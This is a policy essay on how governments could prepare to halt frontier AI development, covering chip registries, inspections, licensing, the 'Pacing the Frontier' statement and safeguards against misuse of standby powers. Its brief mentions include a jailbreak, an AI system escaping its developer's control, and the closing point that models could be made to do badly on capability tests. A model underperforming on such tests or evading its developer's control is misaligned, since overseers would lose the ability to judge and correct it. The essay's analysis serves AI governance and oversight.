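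During the first weeks, governments would rely on spies, satellites, inspections and export data, which they already trust. Wildeford thinks they would not trust complicated new technology on the first day even if it existed, but he expects the resources for building it to grow enormously once the interim deal is in place. Fewer than 100 people now work seriously on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and he would not be surprised if that grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold. He also notes that federal COVID relief came to about $4.6 trillion. A thousandth of that would pay for almost 14 years of the chip agency budgeted earlier.

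He therefore thinks the specialists should leave elaborate mechanisms for later, including highly secure controls in chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. He objects mostly because this work would take up the specialists' time. An engineer who spends 2027 on a chip that might be ready in 2031 has less time to write the inspection manual that a president might need in 2027.

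The comparison with Cuba also supports some early investment. The photographs that started the crisis came from the U-2, a spy plane the United States had been flying since 1956. Kennedy's advisers improvised a policy in 13 days, but they could not have built the plane in that time. Wildeford's model for the next stage is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 vaccine program. It produced an authorized vaccine in about seven months, but the first ones relied on many years of earlier research into mRNA.

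Scaling up so fast would also strain the existing specialists. If 100 specialists became 10,000, each of the original 100 would have about 99 newcomers to train. Experienced arms inspectors and security engineers would have less to learn, but they would still need to know what an AI training cluster looks like and how someone might disguise one.

### A domestic halt needs less preparation

The two sides are partly talking about different halts. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation and little setup time, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. In the simplest version, the government would order companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers.

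An episode in June 2026 partly supports this. According to the newsletter issue *AI #173*, officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who saw no need to shut the model down. They issued an order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:23 p.m. on a Friday, before the two sides agreed on how serious the problem was. Anthropic complied the same day, and its staff met with the administration on Monday.

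More selective restrictions need more preparation. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favors defining in advance when automated AI research becomes too risky, then giving companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safer work. It says this strategy "will be impossible to implement" without preparation now, and warns that a political backlash could lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

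A domestic halt can't last very long if China keeps going. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up with the United States if it stopped, and Wildeford guesses 10 to 14 months. An international halt could last for years or even decades, but each country would need to believe that the other had stopped. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each might have to shut down the large majority of its GPUs for a while.

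The length of the halt also determines how many chips officials have to find. A single group would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents to finish a 2 × 10^28 FLOP training run within a 90-day interim deal. Only the largest cloud companies, and perhaps a few governments, have that many. In a two-year halt, 220,000 would be enough if algorithms kept improving at their 2024 pace. Spies and satellites might be adequate for the 90-day deal, but the two-year halt requires much better records. Even the 90-day deal is less secure if the worry is AI that improves itself, since small experiments could continue on scattered chips.

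One commenter on Wildeford's essay suggested an inspection that needs almost no technology. Inspectors would walk through the large training sites and confirm that no fast network cables connected the server racks. The inspection would reveal few company secrets, and a large training run would be much harder without the cables, though researchers could still use the chips to work on algorithms. Governments could start with this check while they develop better ones.

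A halt on chip production would also be easy to verify. Barnett and colleagues note that rival countries could readily tell whether the few dozen advanced factories were running, and that one country might even be able to impose a halt alone as a last resort. But a production halt would not affect existing chips, and the world's stock has probably grown about fourfold since they wrote. If an interim deal did not cover production, chipmakers producing at the average rate projected for 2027 would add about 27 million H100-equivalents to that stock during a one-month scramble and a three-month deal.

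China also has to want a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A threat to cut off chips, for example, would be less convincing if American officials could not tell where restricted chips were going.

### Where the two sides agree

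Both sides want some work done now. Wildeford asks for supply-chain accounting of computing power, inspection procedures, satellite and heat monitoring, and software that can prove what a machine is running. The first two closely match the shipment tracking and inspections that Barnett and colleagues consider technically ready. The AI Futures Project also wants auditors vetted in advance, agreement on what they may see, and a limit on the number of unmonitored chips.

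Baker and colleagues also expect to rely on people at first. They think investment and testing now will determine whether governments have "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies" when they need them.

The remaining dispute is about equipment that takes years to develop. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a national government that made verification a priority could have minimal versions within months and more robust ones in a few years. They recommend starting early on steps that have to happen one after another. More engineers can test more designs at once, but they still have to wait for a factory to make a chip before they can test it.

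By that estimate, governments would have minimal tools at best when a three-month deal ended, and they would have to keep renewing it for years while they waited for better ones. Wildeford's approach works if spies and inspectors can sustain a deal for that long, but otherwise the delay could cause the deal to collapse. A small research program seems a sensible hedge, provided it doesn't take most of the field's few experts away from more urgent work.

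### How long each measure takes

Wildeford's first two stages last about four months in total, so anything that takes longer will not be ready by the end of the interim deal unless someone starts beforehand. The times below for inspectors and sales records are rough guesses.

| Need | Time required | Can crisis money shorten it? | Cheap step to take now |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Often years, but weeks in a severe crisis | No, though political alarm can | Draft and debate the text |
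| Trained inspectors | Weeks to borrow staff, about a year to train a permanent force | Partly | Write procedures and train a small core team |
| Historical sales data | Months to collect and match | Yes, unless the records are gone | Order companies to keep them |
| Site capacity | About 3 months at a prepared site, usually 18–36 months | Partly | Identify sites with spare power |
| Monitoring equipment for existing chips | Months for a minimal version, a few years for a robust one | Partly | Build prototypes and try to defeat them |
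| New secure chips | 2–5 years to develop, then up to 4 to replace old chips | Only slightly | Fund open designs and testing |

**Laws.** Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it was still not law 19 months later. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bill that was still only a discussion draft when its sponsors released it in June 2026. Congress can move much faster when it is frightened, as when it passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. But a law written that quickly is more likely to have vague terms, and a court could block it during a halt. Finishing a draft before a crisis costs very little and gives critics time to find the mistakes.

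Some powers would be needed before the draft could become law. The AI Futures Project notes that creating an agency able to compel audits might take an act of Congress. Until Congress acts, a president might have to rely on voluntary access or on older laws written for other purposes.

Crisis money helps a lot with staffing inspections, because the government can borrow people from customs, the military and nuclear agencies. Keeping four inspectors on every shift at 100 data centers, around the clock, would still take about 1,700 people, almost six times the enforcement staff of the Bureau of Industry and Security. New inspectors also need security clearances and practice. A core team of perhaps 30 could run drills in ordinary years, then lead the borrowed staff in an emergency.

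In a crisis, a government could find old sales records faster by spending more, but it couldn't recover records that companies had deleted. US export rules generally require exporters to keep records for five years, so a company could discard the paperwork for an H100 it shipped in late 2022 as early as late 2027. Records may also be lost when distributors go out of business. An order to preserve the records would cost far less than collecting and checking them all now. Because servers change hands, the records would not show where the chips have gone since their first sale, but they would give investigators a place to start.

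**Site capacity.** A government with money could outbid other customers for floor space and generators, but it might still have to wait for transformers or a grid connection. Officials don't need to build much capacity in advance for a short halt, because relocated chips can sit switched off in a guarded warehouse. Owners would lose more in a long halt, so the case for planning ahead depends on how quickly they would need their chips back.

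**New chip designs.** More money could fund several designs at once and reserve factory time for the best one. But engineers would still have to make test chips, find flaws and make corrected versions, and owners would still have most of the old hardware. Converting existing chips so that they can run models but not train them may be faster. The AI Futures Project thinks preparing for this conversion could make an international deal quicker to set up and less costly.

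### A simple decision rule

A government should prepare now if:

probability of a halt × loss from being unprepared > cost of preparing now rather than later

The loss from not preparing should include only harm that preparation would prevent and crisis spending could not. The cost of preparing is mainly what the government and companies spend on running the system in the years before a halt. If the halt never comes, this spending brings only side benefits, such as catching smugglers.

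Some of the loss is fairly easy to estimate in dollars. An unprepared government might have to switch off chips that could safely have kept serving customers. The next calculation uses the earlier estimate of 36 million H100-equivalents in the United States. It values an hour of each at $1, about half the hourly rent for an H100, because newer chips provide the same computing power more cheaply. The probabilities and shutdown lengths are illustrations, not forecasts.

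| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a halt within five years | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Chips switched off unnecessarily | 10% for a month | 50% for three months | 80% for a year |
| Loss from being unprepared | $2.6 billion | $39 billion | $250 billion |
| Probability × loss | $26 million | $3.9 billion | $76 billion |
| Registry, costing $450 million over five years | Wait | Prepare | Prepare |
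| Registry, licensing and inspection, costing $5.7 billion over five years | Wait | Wait | Prepare |

With the middle loss, the registry is worth its cost if the chance of a halt is above about 1%, and the full package is worth its cost if the chance is above about 14%. These thresholds assume that each option prevents the whole loss. That overstates what the registry can do, because knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. But at the middle values, the registry would be worth its cost even if it prevented only about 12% of the loss.

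The cheapest steps are worth their cost even in the low case. Preserving sales records, drafting a law and writing inspection procedures would probably cost less than $26 million in total. Research money is harder to judge because it would pay for much more than preparing for a halt. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million. Over five years, either budget would cost about as much as the registry.

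The table leaves out the largest possible loss, a halt that fails because someone finishes a dangerous project on hidden chips. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone would assign that loss an enormous value, and almost any preparation would then pass. People who think a halt would itself be a mistake might see little loss in being unable to enforce one. The rule can't resolve that disagreement, but it can be used to identify measures cheap enough that the size of this loss hardly matters.

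Nobody knows the probability of a halt either. Wildeford told Fortune that many employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI did not want a pause, though their companies wanted to be able to slow down later. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) reports that official Chinese statements have pushed back against a slowdown, while technology and policy experts in China are skeptical but have not rejected the idea. Preparation may also affect the probability. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries, which would make an international halt somewhat more likely.

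The amount of warning is just as uncertain. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that can fully automate coding. They are confident that aggressive restraint would be good by that point. Governments might recognize the danger a year beforehand, or only after an accident. With two years' warning, they could wait before hiring most of the inspectors, but with only two weeks they would have to rely on the inspectors and procedures they already had.

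## Whether standby controls are neutral or a step toward pausing

In the rule for deciding whether to prepare, the probability of a halt is fixed. Supporters of standby controls often assume the same when they call a registry or a license a neutral precaution that people can want whatever they think about pausing AI. But if the controls make a halt more likely, opponents of a pause have a reason to resist them apart from cost or surveillance.

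### The neutrality argument

Supporters reason roughly as follows:

1. The world may at some point need to halt frontier AI development.
2. Being able to halt it is different from deciding to.
3. Having the ability does not commit anyone to using it.
4. People who disagree about pausing can therefore agree to prepare.

Barnett and Scher rely on this reasoning when they write that the ability to stop "should be uncontroversial." They add that people who doubt AI could escape human control should still want this ability, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. Their own reason for wanting it is not neutral, however, because they expect the world to need a halt, possibly for decades.

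Carlsmith calls preparation "building the brakes" and supports it for a different kind of halt, one that lasts only as long as it keeps making AI safer. He thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. People die of other causes during a delay, so he roughly estimates that another year must cut the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He argues that critics who oppose restraint, while accepting that humanity might need it to survive, are in effect planning to die in scenarios where humanity does need it.

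The claim that a halt may be needed is hard to reject, because rejecting it requires certainty that no future evidence could justify one. The distinction between being able to halt and deciding to halt is also sound. The claim about commitment is weaker. Owning a tool does not oblige anyone to use it, but people who own one may use it more often than people who would have to build it first.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

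A public statement from July 28, 2026 is the best evidence that people who disagree about pausing can agree to prepare. Its signers, all employees of AI companies, asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI development. Automated AI development means using AI systems to build their successors. In the full text, which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers don't ask anyone to slow down now or mention chips, registries or licenses.

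akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 signers on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. Among them were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Carlsmith. They were still a minority of their colleagues. An early estimate based on LinkedIn's employee counts put the share at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

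Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the July statement, which asked a government to help create the option to slow or pause AI development. The request combined the companies' positions from June, when Anthropic said the world should have that option and OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

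The signers disagreed about what they were preparing for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools would not become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

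Sawyer's signature is especially good evidence for the neutrality argument, since he doubts that pacing would help. But the signatories may agree only because the statement is vague. thezvi praises the choice of "pace" over "pause" because it let more people sign. "Governance tools" could mean anything from a voluntary agreement between companies to foreign inspectors in every large data center. A draft law with a suspension clause would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

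Supporters outside the companies soon connected the statement to more specific plans. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in a press release, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). IFP recommended that American and Chinese officials jointly write guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.

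According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, critics charged, among other things, that the companies wanted regulations that would favor them, that the signers were signaling virtue or were naive about China, and that worried companies could simply stop. Nate Soares of MIRI instead found the statement too weak. He called it "softpedaling" and would have written explicitly about an option to *stop*.

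### Washington's response

By September, some of the companies' leaders wanted to slow AI development as well as build the controls for doing so. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On September 12, Amodei urged companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with his concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, notes that Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

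President Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins." He allowed that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposed a moratorium because China would get ahead, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, who told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for permission. Later that month, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

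All three men were responding to the September calls to slow down, and none of them addressed the July request for tools. Sacks has a point that companies can do some of this alone. Amodei, for example, promised to bring in outside evaluators whatever his competitors did. But a developer that slows down may lose its place to a competitor. No company can solve that problem alone, and the July signers were asking for help with it.

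The shift from July to September gives opponents of a pause some reason to be suspicious, because less than seven weeks after asking for the option to pause, some of the same people wanted to use it. But the shift is poor evidence that standby controls lead to a halt, because nobody had built any in the meantime. More capable models and a series of security incidents probably did more to change their minds.

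### What neutrality would require

Legal scholars have studied similar disputes over gun registration and surveillance cameras. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), Frederick Schauer observed that people making a slippery-slope argument usually grant that the first step might be acceptable by itself. They therefore need evidence that taking it makes a worse step more likely. Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) describes ways this can happen, including by lowering the cost of the next step and changing people's attitudes.

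Their work suggests treating a control as neutral if holding it can change the probability of a halt only by providing evidence about whether a halt is warranted, such as inspection records showing that a developer has lost control of a model. If the addresses of data centers also counted as evidence, a registry would pass this test automatically, even though those addresses would make a halt easier.

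By this test, a control that works can hardly be neutral. Someone who weighs costs and benefits will order a halt if:

probability of disaster > cost of the halt ÷ (harm from the disaster × chance that the halt prevents it)

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion. An unprepared halt costs $100 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing the disaster, so it is worth ordering if the disaster is more than 20% likely. With a registry and licenses in place, the halt costs $60 billion and works 80% of the time, which lowers the threshold to 7.5%. A president who thought the disaster was 10% likely would order a halt only if officials had prepared for one.

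The numbers are invented, but useful preparation will always lower the threshold for a halt. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the additional halts are ones the president has judged to do more good than harm, just as better brakes let a driver stop where braking used to be dangerous. People who trust the president's judgment can welcome the change, but anyone who doesn't trust it has a reasonable objection, and telling them that the controls are neutral does not help.

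Preparation could also make a deal between rivals more likely. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, one of which puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. That country has a reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush, but holding back can be the better choice if it expects its rival to hold back. When each government can check that the other has stopped, both may choose to stop, even if neither has changed its mind about how dangerous AI is.

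Precise tools could make the broadest measures less likely, because officials who can stop one tenant's training run may not need to freeze a whole industry. An opponent of pausing who expects a public backlash might therefore prefer a license with narrow suspension terms to a national ban on new data centers.

### Four mechanisms tested on real cases

The first worry is that a control is easier to use once it is in place. In 1967, New York City began requiring owners to register rifles and shotguns. In 1991 it banned many semiautomatic models, and the police used the register to write to people who owned them. Canada abolished its registry of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012 and had most of the records destroyed, but still banned about 1,500 models of firearm in 2020. The register made New York's ban easier to enforce, but Canada's ban shows that a government can ban something without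 a complete list of its owners.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which apparently relied on export controls, supports the same conclusion. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two models were unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it because officials thought it had similar capabilities. Restrictions spread from one company to another within about two months, without any purpose-built tool. Opponents of a license can cite this to argue that officials expand the powers they have, and supporters can cite it to argue that refusing to create a license does not prevent suspensions.

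Another concern is that an agency with the power to stop work will look for reasons to use it. Aviation is a counterexample. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration did not ground the model until March 13, after China, the European Union and many other countries had already done so. Critics often say the Food and Drug Administration is too cautious, because the public blames it more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. How readily a chip agency would stop work probably depends on whom it has to please. If it relied on license fees from a few very large companies, it might be too slow to act.

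Thresholds can tighten over time, as chip export controls have shown. The United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips just below the limits, so in October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the limits and extended them to dozens of other countries. In January 2025 it issued the "diffusion rule," which would have required licenses for exports to most of the world and capped how many chips many countries could buy.

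The trend reversed in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the diffusion rule. Companies would have had to comply two days later. The administration eased some restrictions on China in January 2026, but by March it was considering a new permit system for nearly all chip exports. Export controls have therefore grown and shrunk depending on who was in office. The diffusion rule may have been unusually easy to repeal, because companies had not yet reorganized their business around it and had a lot of money at stake.

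A fixed threshold can also come to cover more activity without anyone changing it. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that was worth nearly $80,000 in today's money. Inflation has since brought much smaller transactions under the rule. Falling chip prices would likewise bring cheaper purchases under a fixed limit on computing power. But officials who can adjust the limit to prevent this can also tighten it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would let a 15-member council vote on urgent changes if it fails to reach a consensus within 24 hours. With a quorum of ten, six votes could be enough to tighten the limits for every country in the treaty.

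The last mechanism is a change in attitudes. Volokh argues that people sometimes take the existence of a law as evidence that what it permits is right. If officials stop 6,000 chips in a drill every year, stopping 6 million may seem less extraordinary. This mechanism is the hardest to test because attitudes change for many reasons. Registration alone does not seem to have this effect, since governments have registered cars for more than a century without coming close to banning them. Drills might have it, because they more closely resemble a halt.

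### The objection that preparation is too little

Some people who want a halt have the opposite worry. The treaty draft, which regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone's life, advises governments against smaller steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and that the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late. It still refers governments that prefer to start with smaller steps to work by MIRI's technical governance team.

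Preparation can also serve as an excuse for delay. In 1980, Congress created a ten-year research program on acid rain. For much of that decade, the Reagan administration argued that the government needed more research before it could order large cuts in pollution, and Congress did not require them until 1990. A government under pressure to slow AI could similarly fund a chip registry, announce that it was taking the problem seriously, and put off any decision until the registry was complete.

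The acid rain research did give Congress better information, and a registry would make a later halt more effective. Whether the treaty proposal's advice is sound therefore depends on how much time is left and whether preparation would replace a halt. In the United States, where the president opposes a slowdown, the government would probably not order a halt if it didn't prepare for one. If a government were seriously considering a halt, a long preparation program could do more harm.

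### Registry, consolidation and license

| Control | What it changes about a halt | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Officials can find chips faster but gain no authority to stop them | Close to neutral by itself |
| Consolidation | Officials have fewer sites to reach and watch | Little effect on the chance of a short halt, more on a long one |
| License with a suspension clause | Officials can stop selected work within hours | Not neutral |

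A chip registry has uses besides enforcing a halt, such as catching smugglers, so creating one is weak evidence that a government plans to pause. The registry becomes less neutral if officials also record every tenant and every move between buildings, because they would need those details mainly to enforce a halt.

It is harder to tell whether consolidation is neutral or a step toward pausing. The small clusters that a government would move hold only about 1% of the country's AI computing power, so moving them would hardly affect a three-month halt on the leading developers. But a government would have little reason to move them except to prepare for a long halt, so companies would take forced relocation in ordinary times as a sign that it expected one.

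A suspension clause in a license can change who decides whether to order a halt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some president in the next five years will want a halt, and a 40% chance that Congress would then agree. If a halt requires a new law, its probability is 4%. If the license lets the president order one alone, the probability is 10%. The probability rises because Congress no longer has to agree, not because anyone has better information about AI. A license that covered only inspection and reporting would avoid this problem, but officials could not use it to order a halt.

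### Safeguards and what they give up

Congress could limit the purposes for which officials may use the records. If the permitted purposes exclude enforcing a halt, officials will have to wait for a new law during a crisis, but including it will do little to reassure opponents of a pause. Congress can also remove the limit later. In 1942 it suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau later gave the names and addresses of some Japanese Americans to another agency.

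An expiration date forces lawmakers to review a power, but the review helps only if they know how officials have used it. The government secretly relied on a section of the 2001 Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress extended that section several times. A leak revealed the program in 2013, and when the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. A licensing law should therefore require officials to publish every suspension. An expiration date also reduces readiness, because the power might expire during a halt, or a developer might drag out a court case until it did. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting existing orders continue for 90 days after the law lapses.

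The strongest protection against drift is to require a separate law before anyone can order a halt. In the example above, this would bring the probability back down to 4%. But even if Congress acted as fast as it did on the Patriot Act, a developer could keep working for about six weeks. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could complete about 36% of a training run the size of the largest known in late 2025 if they used 16-bit arithmetic, or about 70% if they used 8-bit.

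One compromise is to let the president order a halt that ends after 45 days unless Congress votes to continue it. The model license described earlier is looser, because it allows renewals for up to a year before Congress has to approve. The default matters because Congress can end a national emergency against the president's wishes only by passing a law that the president can veto, and presidents have kept the 1979 emergency over Iran in force for more than 45 years. However, automatic expiry might discourage China from stopping its own developers, since the American halt could end in six weeks.

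Independent auditors could check who has used the register and whether each suspension met the legal grounds. Their independence would need protection. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, which is supposed to be independent, were reporting informally to a White House office. A president would find it harder to influence auditors who answered to Congress. They should review suspensions afterward, because waiting for their approval would slow an urgent order. Audits would still give more people access to sensitive records about chips and tenants.

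These safeguards all help prevent the controls from being used too readily, but none addresses the worry that preparation will become an excuse for delay. A required vote might help with both problems. The law could list in advance the kinds of evidence that would trigger a vote, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control or tests showing that a system can do most AI research unaided. If the agency reported such evidence, Congress would have to vote on a halt within ten days. Lawmakers could still vote no, but they could not put off the decision by asking for more preparation. However, companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, and officials might argue for weeks over whether the evidence met the standard.
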